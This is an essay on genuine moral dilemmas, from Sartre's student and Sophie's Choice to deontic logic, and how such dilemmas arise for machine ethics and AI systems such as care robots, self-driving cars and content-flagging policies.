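# Genuine moral dilemmas, the sacrifice and self-sacrifice cases, and what they test in machine ethics

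## What moral dilemmas are and why machines meet them

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent morally ought to do each of two things, can do either, and cannot do both. Greek tragedy has many examples, such as Sophocles's *Antigone*, whose heroine ought to bury her brother and also ought to obey the ruler who has forbidden the burial. Philosophers use such cases to test moral theories, though some of them doubt that any dilemma is impossible to resolve. More recently, researchers have begun to ask what follows when the agent is a machine, and companies that run AI systems now meet versions of the problem in their ordinary work.

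OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a moral dilemma in June 2025. Its automated system detected an account that broke the company's rules, and human reviewers had to decide whether to tell the police. The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated the matter. Some took the posts as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's owner, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not seen the "credible and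 imminent planning" it required for a referral to the police. O'Leary described such referrals as hard choices between users' privacy and public safety.

In June 2025 the staff at OpenAI had only the account to go on, and a reviewer who sends every alarming conversation to the police will also report people who were venting or writing fiction. Whether there was a right answer that they missed only because they could not see the future is therefore debatable, even if anyone who knows what happened in Tumbler Ridge will want to say there was. It is also unclear whose standpoint should decide. The account's owner had some claim to privacy, the people of the town had a claim to protection, and an outsider with no stake might weigh the two differently from either. The question of what to do could also fall to a machine. At OpenAI software flagged the account and people decided how to respond,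 but nothing in the technology prevents software from making that decision too.

### A borrowed weapon and a student in wartime

One of the oldest standard examples of a moral dilemma comes from Plato's *Republic*, and it has an easy answer. Socrates is talking with Cephalus and questions the idea that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts. In his counterexample, a friend leaves his weapons with someone while in his right mind, then asks for them back when he is out of his mind. Socrates says no one would think it right to return them, or to insist on telling the whole truth to a man in that condition, and Cephalus agrees at once.

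The person holding the weapons is morally required both to return what belongs to the friend and to prevent harm. Socrates later insists that a deposit is still a debt, so the friend's illness does not cancel the first requirement. Cephalus's son Polemarchus, who takes over the argument, justifies the exception by saying that returning the weapons would harm the friend himself, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a danger to others. On both readings, the requirement to return the weapons is *overridden*, the term philosophers use when a requirement gives way to a stronger one in a particular case. Little is lost here, since the owner can have his weapons back when he recovers.

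The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) described a conflict on which people still disagree. During the Second World War, a student asked him for advice. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father leaned towards collaboration with the Germans. The student lived alone with his mother and was her only consolation. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay and help her to live. Staying was sure to help her, but leaving might achieve nothing, because he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. The war, however, concerned a whole nation, and his mother was one person.

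Sartre considered where the student might have looked for an answer. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it was unclear which neighbour and which road that meant. Under Immanuel Kant's ethics, he should never treat a person merely as a means, but he risked treating the soldiers who fought on his behalf that way if he stayed, and his mother that way if he left. The student himself proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre objected that only acting on a feeling would prove its strength. The student could know that he loved his mother enough to stay with her only by having stayed, so he could not appeal to that love in advance to justify staying. Asking for advice did not help much either, because a person who picks an adviser already has a fair idea of what the adviser will recommend. Sartre told the student that he was free and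 had to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two ways to understand the student's difficulty. Some readers attribute it to his ignorance of the consequences. If he had known that he would make a real difference to the defeat of the Germans, he ought to have gone; if he had known that he would fill in forms, he ought to have stayed. Other readers hold that the two requirements carry equal weight and that better information would not have helped. The detail about the Spanish camp favours the first reading. The problem about using people as means favours the second, since it would remain even if the student knew exactly how his war would go. Deciding between these readings requires a stricter account of a genuine moral dilemma, in which neither requirement is overridden. It does not require accepting Sartre's own conclusion that no general morality could have guided the student,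 which is weakly supported because it generalises from the failure of two doctrines.

### The basic terms

A *moral requirement* is something an agent morally ought to do, such as repaying a loan. A *permission* leaves the agent free to act or not; someone with a free evening may read or go for a walk. *Supererogation* is doing something morally good that goes beyond what morality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern discussion began in 1958, when the philosopher J. O. Urmson objected to sorting all acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three, because his act is far better than merely permitted, but nobody could blame him for not doing it.

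Whether a choice is a moral dilemma can depend on whether an option is required or supererogatory, meaning admirable but beyond duty. Sartre's student believed he had a duty to his mother and a duty to join the Free French. If joining was supererogatory, his only duty was to his mother, and his choice was painful but not a moral dilemma.

Two families of moral theory come up throughout this report. The first, *consequentialism*, holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, whose classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, measured outcomes in pleasure and pain. For them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, not because of the promise itself. They held that a small gain for many people justifies a large loss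 for a few only if the total balance of pleasure over pain is higher than under any alternative, so the popular summary of their view, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading.

*Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. In its most familiar form, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), an agent must not murder an innocent person even to stop two other people from committing murder. A consequentialist who counts murders among the bad things to minimise will find this hard to understand. Deontologists answer that each agent must obey the prohibition but has no duty to maximise obedience to it across the world.

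That answer relies on *agent-relative reasons*, which hold for one person because of who they are or what they would be doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a woman who has a reason to phone her friend. If the reason is only that the call will make somebody happy, calling a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do equally well, and the reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that the person she calls is *her* friend, the reason is agent-relative. Sartre's student had an agent-relative reason to stay, because his mother needed her son and no other Frenchman could take his place. His wish to avenge his brother was just as personal, but he shared the reason to defeat an unjust aggressor with everyone else who could help.

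*Machine ethics* is the study of how to build systems that take moral considerations into account in their own choices. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) gives the example of a prototype robot vacuum cleaner with an ethics module added so that it considers the lives of animals, such as a ladybird in its path. The neighbouring field of AI alignment aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The two fields overlap, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik complain in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that writers often use the names interchangeably. They say that researchers in machine ethics start from moral philosophy and try to build ethical theories into machines, while alignment researchers more often start from what people value or can agree on.

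### Doing nothing is also an option with victims

A machine can sometimes stay out of a moral conflict by declining to act, as when a chatbot refuses to write a cruel joke and nobody is worse off. But in a dilemma, refusing to act is itself one of the options. As Sartre wrote, "if I do not choose, that is still a choice." If the student puts off his decision for a year, he spends that year with his mother. OpenAI's leaders also made a decision, right or wrong, when they did not send the account to the police.

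Three kinds of machine show how the problem arises, and the first two come from Misselhorn. One is a care system in an old woman's flat that detects she has not moved for some time. Calling her relatives at once may intrude on her privacy if she is only napping, but waiting may mean that a doctor reaches her too late to help.

A self-driving car that cannot stop must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Hitting the first group would kill two elderly women and severely injure two elderly men. Hitting the second would kill a child and severely injure a young woman and another child.

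An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on its own) is sorting a user's mail and finds messages that look like preparations for an attack. Reporting them would breach the user's privacy over what may be a tasteless joke, but staying silent would leave possible victims without a warning.

The car case resembles the trolley problem, Philippa Foot's thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. Such cases are rare on real roads. The care system case is closer to what machines will mostly face, since people lie still every day and the system has to handle each silence somehow.

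Sartre's remark implies that an omission needs a justification like any other option, and "the machine did nothing" is not one. None of this shows that standing by is as bad as doing harm, which many deontologists deny. In one of their examples, a person who holds a baby's head under water kills it, while a person who sees a baby face down in a puddle and walks on fails to save it. They judge the two under different rules, even though both are terrible.

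Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the AI model should behave. The company writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside, though it is sometimes justified. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has a commercial reason to dislike refusals, but the argument doesn't depend on that motive. A person who asks about a dangerous combination of medicines and gets an evasive reply may be worse off than one who gets a frank answer.

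A machine should often pass the decision to a human. But the car has no time to do that, and the care system's decision is itself about when to call someone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, humans did take over, and they faced the same conflict.

### A machine's decision is a policy

Sartre's student decided once, for himself, but a designer who sets how many minutes a care system waits before raising the alarm decides for every flat that uses it, months or years before any particular person lies motionless. Because copies of one system behave alike, fifty thousand of them will also tend to make the same mistake, whereas nurses who disagree about when to ring the family will make different ones.

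OpenAI's threshold for going to the police was a policy of this kind, covering a service with hundreds of millions of users. After the shooting, O'Leary wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that a conversation may now justify a referral even if the user never mentions the target, the means and the timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. The change addresses the Tumbler Ridge case, but it also applies to every other account, and the letter gives no estimate of how many more people OpenAI will refer to the police.

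Suppose that automated detection flags a million conversations a year, and that ten of them come from people who will go on to attack someone. A threshold that catches nine of the ten and wrongly selects one in a hundred of the rest would report nine dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones to the police. A lower threshold might catch the tenth attacker but add several thousand false reports. A reviewer reading one file weighs one person's privacy against one possible attack, while the person who sets the threshold has to weigh the totals. A deontologist may object even to comparing totals, since each of the 10,000 has a claim not to be reported without good grounds, and that claim is no weaker because many others have it too.

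Misselhorn thinks it is too simple to say that the designers, and never the machine, face the dilemma. Programmers give a system procedures for making decisions, but they cannot foresee every decision it will make. She compares such systems to chess programs, which beat the people who wrote them, and to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. So she argues that it makes sense to speak of an artificial agent.

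The comparison with Go is fair as far as prediction goes, but it leaves out that everyone agrees on what counts as winning in Go. People disagree about what counts as success for the care system, and its designers have to settle that, by a written rule or through training examples, even if they cannot foresee what the system will do in a particular case.

Acting in many places at once can also change which option is right in a single case. Socrates thought it obvious that one need not always tell the truth to a friend who has lost his mind, and most people would forgive the lie. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie or actively deceive, even in the small ways that people excuse in one another, though Claude may decline to share what it thinks. Part of the company's reasoning is that Claude talks with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game". A lie that seems kind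 in one conversation can damage the trust of everyone else who relies on the model, because they know they are talking to the same system. If that is right, it could be acceptable for a person to pretend the weapons were lost but wrong for a machine to do the same.

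## What makes a moral dilemma genuine

A moral dilemma is genuine only if nothing overrides either of the two conflicting requirements, so the case of the borrowed weapons does not qualify. Most of the philosophical debate is about whether any case qualifies.

If a genuine moral dilemma exists, the agent in it will do something wrong whatever he or she chooses. How much this matters depends on what "wrong" means, as Sayre-McCord (2013) points out in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*. He uses the word for an act that gives appropriate grounds for blame, condemnation or guilt. If it meant only that something of value was lost, everyone could agree that dilemmas exist, and little would follow.

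### Choices that are hard for other reasons

Some choices are agonising even when the agent knows which option is right. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a survey of the psychological research, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a soldier who leaves injured civilians to die because treating them would endanger his fellow soldiers and break his orders. He may be sure he is doing the right thing and still find it heart-wrenching, as a good person would. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call this a genuine dilemma because they use the term for any clash between weighty moral reasons. They reserve "ultimate dilemma" for a case in which every option is wrong, and philosophers argue about this narrower sense.

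In a hidden-answer case, one requirement overrides the other, but the agent cannot tell which. Philosophers call this an epistemic conflict, and both sides of the debate accept that such conflicts occur. For example, a doctor who has time for only one of two patients may not know which is in greater danger. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus imagined a different doctor, whose two patients need him equally. Greenspan (1983) reads Marcus as denying that this doctor's problem is uncertainty, since he ought to save each patient and cannot save both.

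A tie is less troubling than a genuine dilemma, because two options can be equally good without both being required. Someone who can afford only one donation and finds two equally good charities has no reason to prefer one, but he has no duty to give to both, so he does everything he ought to do by giving to either.

People also bring conflicts on themselves, for instance by making two promises when they know they can keep only one. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets these cases aside because the agent could have avoided the conflict by behaving properly earlier. Opponents of dilemmas disagree about whether that is a good enough reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Donagan held that self-imposed dilemmas are possible and reveal no deep flaw in a moral theory, while Thomas Hill replied that guilty people, too, are morally required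 to act rightly from now on. Hill has a point, since the person with two promises still needs to know which one to break. But failing to answer that question is a less serious flaw in a theory than failing to guide someone who faces a conflict through no fault of their own.

All of these cases involve a single agent. Two people can also have duties that they cannot both fulfill, but each may still know exactly what to do.

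### When more facts do not help

One proposed mark of a genuine dilemma is that it survives full information, as some readers think the conflict of Sartre's student would.

Many apparent dilemmas fail this test, but passing it proves little, because someone can know all the facts and still be unsure how much each duty weighs. McConnell, an opponent of dilemmas who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on them, compares moral conflicts with questions in history and physics, where evidence can support rival hypotheses. Not knowing which hypothesis is correct is no reason to think that neither is. So people who deny that dilemmas exist do not have to give the right answer to every example. The comparison is a little generous to his side, because a historian can usually say what sort of document would settle a question, whereas it is hard to say what else the student could look for once he has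 all the facts.

McConnell also argues, more directly, that our ordinary reactions to such cases assume there is a right answer to find. People in the student's position ask for advice beforehand and often wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing, and most of us find both reactions reasonable. But if the student faced a genuine dilemma, an adviser who knew it could only tell him that he ought to do each of the two things, which he already believed. His later doubts would be just as easy to answer, because he would have failed in one of his duties whichever he chose.

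McConnell considers the natural reply that it makes sense to ask because nobody inside a conflict can be sure it is genuine. He responds that a believer in dilemmas then cannot identify even one and must accept their existence on faith. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from examples, but it does not prove that dilemmas do not exist. McConnell is in a similar position, because he cannot produce the hidden answers he thinks are there.

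### A small improvement to one option

Suppose the student finds that neither staying nor going is better. The two options may be equally good, and if they are not, philosophers call them *incomparable*. A small improvement to one option can show which is the case. Imagine that the Free French offer to pay his mother a modest allowance while he is away, which makes going slightly better than it was. If the options had been equally good before, going would now be better than staying, and he should go. If the allowance brings him no closer to an answer, the options were incomparable.

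This test is useful because "neither requirement is overridden" could otherwise mean only that the two weigh the same. But an opponent can reasonably reply that the student may be a poor judge of small differences between large goods. A person who lifts two heavy sacks and cannot tell which is heavier will still be unable to tell after adding a coin to one, even though each sack has an exact weight.

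Two options can also be incomparable when morality requires neither. For someone choosing between a career in law and one in music, a small rise in the lawyer's salary may not settle the choice, yet no one would say that he will do wrong whichever he picks. The test therefore helps to show that neither of two moral requirements overrides the other, but it doesn't establish that there are two requirements.

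### Sophie's Choice

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die.

Sophie's case is harder than Sartre's for those who deny that genuine dilemmas exist. They can always suggest that one of two conflicting rules takes priority in the case at hand. But Sophie's reason to save one child is the same as her reason to save the other, and a rule can't override itself. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

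The best reply is that Sophie is required only to save one child *or* the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to Michael Zimmerman and defends it with a comparison. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say she does wrong whichever she saves. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, holds a similar view. He accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but he thinks the only real obligation in them is to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting claims. On this view, Marcus's doctor would have done his whole duty by saving one patient.

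The distinction between *obligation dilemmas* and *prohibition dilemmas* helps explain why the reply is less convincing for Sophie than for the doctor. In an obligation dilemma, the agent ought to do each of two things, as Sartre's student believed he should. In a prohibition dilemma, everything the agent can do is forbidden. Sophie must not hand over either child, and she must not let both die by refusing. Unlike the rescuer at the lake, who leaves somebody unaided, she has to pick a child for the guard to kill. Saying that she ought to save one or the other implies that she may give up either, which some philosophers cannot accept.

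Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe two views of Sophie's choice. On one, selecting your own child for death is absolutely wrong, even when the alternative is worse and the child would have died anyway. On the other, Sophie does nothing wrong because she does the best she can, even if it feels wrong. Both views can accept that she should choose, since both children will die if she refuses. The symmetry of the case cannot settle their disagreement about whether she does wrong by choosing.

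The small-improvement test raises a further doubt about treating the children's claims as equal weights. Suppose one child is slightly healthier and so a little more likely to survive the camp. If the claims had balanced exactly, Sophie would now be morally required to give up the sicker child, but few people would tell her so. A defender of the "one or the other" reply could plausibly answer that such a small difference does not remove her permission to save either, but then he is no longer treating the children's claims as weights on a scale.

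### Guilt whichever way one acts

*Moral residue* is the guilt, regret or duty to make amends that remains after someone makes a choice in a moral conflict. Bernard Williams and Marcus both used it to argue that dilemmas are real. Sartre's student will rightly feel guilty whether he abandons his mother to join the Free French or stays with her and leaves the fight to others. Guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, so he will have done wrong either way.

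The argument relies on the guilt being appropriate, not just felt. Someone too jaded to feel anything about a choice between innocent lives still faces a grave moral conflict, as Demaree-Cotton and Kahane observe, while a person racked with guilt over breaking a trivial promise does not.

McConnell objects that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad. But he might feel *regret*, which is appropriate whenever something of value has been lost, or *remorse*, which includes the belief that he did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, though she has done nothing wrong. The strength of the feeling does not distinguish the two, since regret can be more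 intense than remorse. Anyone who insists that the student should feel remorse must already believe that he did wrong.

A second objection is that guilt and amends can be fitting even for people who did nothing wrong. McConnell describes Bill, a careful driver with the right of way, who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled slides under Bill's car. Bill could not have seen him coming. He still feels guilty, and we would think it strange if he said calmly that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. W. D. Ross likewise thought that a person who rightly breaks a minor promise to help somebody in need should still make it up to the person he let down.

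These objections defeat the residue argument as a proof. Defenders can still say that Sophie feels guilt, not just regret like the medic's. But Bill's guilt also seems deeper than regret, and he never faced a moral conflict. He and Sophie both had a direct part in a child's death, and their guilt may reflect only that.

### The argument from what an obligation necessitates

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for dilemmas. Part of the reason is practical. An agent who learns from a theory that he ought to do two incompatible things still does not know what to do. Some philosophers who reject dilemmas also argue that they lead to contradictions.

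A dilemma leads to a contradiction only if we add principles from *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. Let O(A) stand for "the student ought to stay with his mother" and O(B) for "the student ought to join the Free French". Both can be true even though he cannot do both. Even "he ought to stay" and "he ought not to stay" do not contradict each other. The denial of "he ought to stay" is "it is not the case that he ought to stay", which would also be true if he were free to do as he liked.

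One argument uses two of them. *Deontic consistency* is the principle that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. The other, which can be called the *necessitation principle*, is that if doing one thing necessitates another, and the first is obligatory, then so is the second. The argument then runs as follows:

1. O(A): the student ought to stay.
2. O(B): he ought to join.
3. He cannot do both.
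4. So joining necessitates not staying (from 3).
5. If joining necessitates not staying, and he ought to join, then he ought not to stay (the necessitation principle).
6. So he ought not to stay (from 2, 4 and 5).
7. But it is not the case that he ought not to stay (from 1, by deontic consistency).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The first three lines describe the dilemma, so a person who accepts both principles has to conclude that the student is not in a genuine dilemma. Earl Conee and Zimmerman regard the principles as true by virtue of what "ought" means, so they deny that genuine dilemmas exist.

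Many defenders of dilemmas instead reject the necessitation principle, for a reason that does not depend on dilemmas. Bandaging a robbery victim necessitates that somebody has robbed him. So if a passer-by ought to bandage him, the principle seems to imply that somebody ought to have robbed him, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the Good Samaritan paradox. It is less damaging here than it looks, because the passer-by does not commit the robbery. A narrower principle that covered only the agent's own conduct would avoid the paradox and still support the inference from line 2 to line 6, since not staying is the student's own conduct.

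McConnell notes, however, that two defenders of dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon and Bas van Fraassen, accepted the necessitation principle. They therefore have to give up deontic consistency, though Lemmon himself thought that a logic of obligation without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Deontic consistency follows from two simpler ideas, that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that whatever is permissible is not forbidden, so they must also give up one of those.

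The argument works better against some dilemmas than others. In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) held that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas, and Sophie's situation supports his view. Suppose she must not name the first child, name the second, or refuse to choose. Not naming the first child necessitates only that she either name the second or refuse to choose. The necessitation principle therefore never implies that she both ought to do and ought not to do the same act, so it doesn't produce the contradiction that it would if she had only two options.

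### The argument from "ought" implies "can"

Another argument begins with the same three lines and adds different principles. One is that *"ought" implies "can"*: nobody has a duty to do what he is unable to do. The other is *agglomeration*, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. After line 3, the argument continues:

4. If O(A) and O(B), then the student ought to do both (agglomeration).
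5. So he ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. If he ought to do both, then he can do both ("ought" implies "can").
7. So it is not the case that he ought to do both (from 3 and 6).

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The same argument applies to Sophie. If she must avoid each of her three options, then by agglomeration she must avoid all three, which she cannot do.

Williams kept the principle that "ought" implies "can" and rejected agglomeration. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes his reason: no one who understands that he is in a conflict believes that he ought to do both things; "what he thinks is that he ought to do each of them." Van Fraassen also gave up agglomeration. Lemmon instead took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not imply "can". His choice has some support outside dilemmas. A man who gambles away the money he borrowed cannot repay it,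 but his creditor will still say that he ought to.

Williams's solution does not avoid the argument about necessitation. He thought that whenever someone both ought and ought not to do something, the conflict consists of two separate duties that the facts make incompatible. In Greek legend, for example, Agamemnon ought to further his expedition against Troy and ought not to kill his daughter, but he cannot do both because a goddess demands the killing. By the necessitation principle, however, if he ought to further the expedition, he ought to do what it requires, so he both ought and ought not to kill his daughter. Williams, too, therefore has to reject either that principle or deontic consistency.

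Beirlaen agrees with Williams about dilemmas but thinks he went too far in rejecting agglomeration entirely. He borrows an example from the philosopher and logician John Horty. By law, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to perform the alternative service, but in standard deontic logic that conclusion requires agglomeration, which combines the two duties into one. Beirlaen proposes to combine duties only when the agent can fulfil both, as Smith can and Sartre's student cannot.

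Marcus instead argued that a moral code can produce dilemmas and still be consistent. She called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world, so she attributed the conflict to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't help the person who faces the conflict. A defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and also be candid with the court can't do both if her client commits perjury, even if clients in another possible world never do. As Greenspan explains, Marcus added a second-order principle that people should avoid situations in which their duties conflict, which answers part of this objection. A lawyer could follow this principle by warning clients beforehand about what she would have to disclose.

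Agglomeration and "ought" implies "can" together entail that anyone who ought to do each of two things is able to do both. In her principle, Marcus treats that ability as something to aim for and does not assume that people always have it. So she cannot accept both principles without restriction, which the argument requires, but her definition of consistency does not by itself determine which one to give up.

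Defenders of dilemmas can reject this second argument more easily than the first. It relies on agglomeration and "ought" implies "can", both of which are open to doubt for reasons unrelated to dilemmas. The first argument relies on deontic consistency, which is difficult to give up, and on the necessitation principle, but the usual objection to that principle does not affect the step the argument needs. The case against obligation dilemmas, such as the student's, is therefore fairly strong. The case against prohibition dilemmas with three or more options, such as Sophie's, is weaker because only the second argument applies to them.

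### Requirements that nothing can outweigh

Ross believed that every moral rule can give way in some circumstances. If he was right, opponents of dilemmas can hope that one of the rules gives way in every conflict. Lisa Tessman denies that all moral requirements can give way like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes *negotiable* requirements, whose violation some other good can make up for, from *non-negotiable* ones, whose violation imposes a loss that no one should have to bear. The requirement to keep a lunch appointment is negotiable, but Sophie's requirement to protect each of her children is non-negotiable, because saving one child does not make up for the death of the other. Tessman argues that non-negotiable requirements can conflict, and that anyone caught between two of them inevitably fails morally.

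Donagan's position offers a reply, because he also believed in absolute moral rules but thought they contain unstated conditions. On his view, an apparent exception to a rule is a case the rule never covered. Perhaps the true rule is that a parent must never give up a child to a killer *unless refusing would only add another death*. Sophie would then break no rule, even though her choice is terrible.

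This keeps absolute rules from conflicting, but someone has to work out what the conditions are, and usually the only evidence is our judgement about the disputed cases. People will add the condition only if they think Sophie does no wrong. Donagan therefore shows that absolute rules need not produce dilemmas, but whether they do depends on what the rules are. Tessman faces a similar difficulty, because a loss that no one should have to bear may be a terrible misfortune without being anyone's wrongdoing.

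### What a contradiction does to a program

People can live with some inconsistency in their beliefs. A program that reasons by classical logic cannot, because in classical logic any statement at all follows from a contradiction. Take the care system that detects that an old woman has not moved for some time. Suppose its programmers have given it conflicting duties along with the principles above, so that it concludes both that it ought to call her relatives and that this is not the case. It can then reason as follows:

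1. The system ought to call the relatives.
2. So either the system ought to call the relatives or it ought to unlock the front door.
3. It is not the case that the system ought to call the relatives, so it ought to unlock the front door.

Line 2 is valid because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Line 3 is valid because when one part of a true "either–or" statement is false, the other must be true. The same argument would work for any action, not just unlocking the door. Logicians call this *explosion*. In practice the program might not derive the absurd conclusion, but its logic would provide no grounds for rejecting it.

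Dropping deontic consistency stops "ought to call" and "ought not to call" from producing a contradiction, but it doesn't solve the problem if programmers keep agglomeration. The system would then have a single duty to both call and not call. Since everything follows from that impossible combination, the necessitation principle would give the system a duty to do anything.

Beirlaen's restriction blocks this derivation because the system cannot carry out both duties. But if the program also uses the necessitation principle, it can still derive an unwarranted duty. Suppose the system ought to call the relatives and ought to leave the woman undisturbed, and cannot do both. The first duty implies that it ought to call the relatives or delete its records. The system can fulfil this new duty and leave the woman undisturbed by deleting its records, so the restricted rule allows it to combine the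 two. Deleting the records is the only way to fulfil the combined duty, so it follows that the system ought to delete them.

Van Fraassen's approach avoids this by first sorting the original commands into the largest groups that an agent can obey together, and only then drawing conclusions, from one group at a time. If the care system has the commands "call the relatives", "do not call the relatives" and "record the time", there are two such groups, one with the command to call and one with the command not to. Both include recording the time, and neither implies deleting the records. The approach also handles Smith's case correctly, because his two duties belong to the same group and together imply alternative service.

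Horty developed this idea using *default logic*, in which a rule supports a conclusion unless something defeats it. Some researchers now want to combine his work with machine learning. A review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways of getting from reasons to obligations. On the *credulous* approach, an agent ought to do whatever at least one acceptable group of rules supports, so the care system ought to call and also ought not to call. On the *sceptical* approach, an agent ought to do only what every such group supports, so the care system ought to record the time but has no duty to call and no duty not to.

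The choice between these approaches resembles the dispute over Sophie. Defenders of dilemmas will prefer the credulous approach, which keeps both requirements. The sceptical approach is closer to the view of Zimmerman and Brink that the agent only has to satisfy one or the other. Either approach would keep the program from concluding that it ought to unlock the door, but neither determines whether it should call while the woman is still not moving.

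## When different perspectives can each be rational

The care system owes its two duties to different people. The old woman may want to be left alone, while her daughter wants a call at the first sign of trouble, and neither is unreasonable. Such cases might suggest that a genuine moral dilemma arises wherever several perspectives each rationally support a different answer. A *perspective* here is one party's standpoint, including the reasons that hold for that party.

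*Rational divergence* occurs when different perspectives support different answers and nobody has made a factual or logical mistake. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) gives a well-known example. Six people will die unless they get a drug. One of them, David, owns the whole supply and needs all of it to survive. The other five need only a fifth each. David has good reason to take the drug, and the five have good reason to want it divided among them, though all six agree on the facts.

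### What does not count as rational divergence

If the five believed that half the dose would save David and he believed it would not, their disagreement would be factual, and a pharmacist could settle it. If David persuaded himself that the five would probably recover anyway, because he could not bear to think otherwise, he would be biased.

Selfishness is harder to separate, because David does put himself first. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) suggests that the difference lies in how much priority a person gives his own interests. Most people think that someone may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but not his own umbrella. A selfish person gives his interests more priority than he is entitled to. How much he is entitled to is a moral question, so nobody can judge a case to be rational divergence without taking some moral position.

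Rational divergence does not require moral relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of a person or a culture. David and the five can all accept that anyone may put his own survival ahead of a stranger's, and this same standard will still favour different outcomes for different people.

Sobel (2014) discusses a principle that the philosopher David Enoch proposed for a different kind of conflict, a clash of tastes. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers tennis and the other a film, neither should insist on their own choice; they should take turns deciding or flip a coin. If the wish to go on living were a preference of that sort, the owner of the drug would have to toss a coin for it, but few people think he must.

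Perspectives can diverge without any moral disagreement about the same act. David may hope that a nurse with a supply of the drug will give it to him, and still agree that she ought to give it to the five. He and the five then want different things but agree about her duty. People may also differ in what each is permitted to do, as when David may keep his own drug but the nurse may not keep it for him. They disagree morally about the same act only when they differ about what the nurse ought to do. Several of the arguments for rational divergence establish only a weaker kind of difference.

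### Self-interest and the general good

Two perspectives can diverge within one person. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick looked for an argument that would lead a rational egoist, who aims only at his own greatest happiness, to aim at everyone's. The argument works if the egoist says that his happiness is good and therefore part of the good of the universe, since other people's happiness is then good in the same way, but it fails if he says only that his happiness is the rational goal for *him*. Sidgwick took this second position seriously because he held that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us cares about the quality of his own existence in a way that he does not care about the existence of others.

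It seemed to him equally certain, as certain as an axiom of arithmetic, that he ought to treat others as he thought they should treat him, and to do what would promote the happiness of all. He therefore accepted what philosophers call the dualism of practical reason. Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, defines it as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality".

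In ordinary life, duty and self-interest usually recommend the same thing. They would always do so if God rewarded people for doing their duty, but Sidgwick found that he only wished this were true, and he noted that a large proportion of human wishes are disappointed. Without that guarantee, he wrote, practical reason is "divided against itself" in the rare cases where duty and self-interest conflict. It then stops being a motive on either side, and the stronger non-rational impulse decides. He inferred that people would have to give up hope of making morality completely rational, but not that they should give up morality.

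The conflict between duty and self-interest is deep, but it is not a moral dilemma. A person torn between his duty and his survival knows what his duty is but also has a strong reason not to do it. The dualism also gives self-interest too much weight to explain ordinary moral opinion. It implies that an egoist can rationally save his umbrella before a stranger's life if that makes him happier.

### David and the five strangers

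Most people hold a more moderate view, that each person may give his own life and limbs some priority over those of strangers. This permission is agent-relative because it concerns what is one's own. The dispute about David's drug is largely about whether anybody else can make use of his permission.

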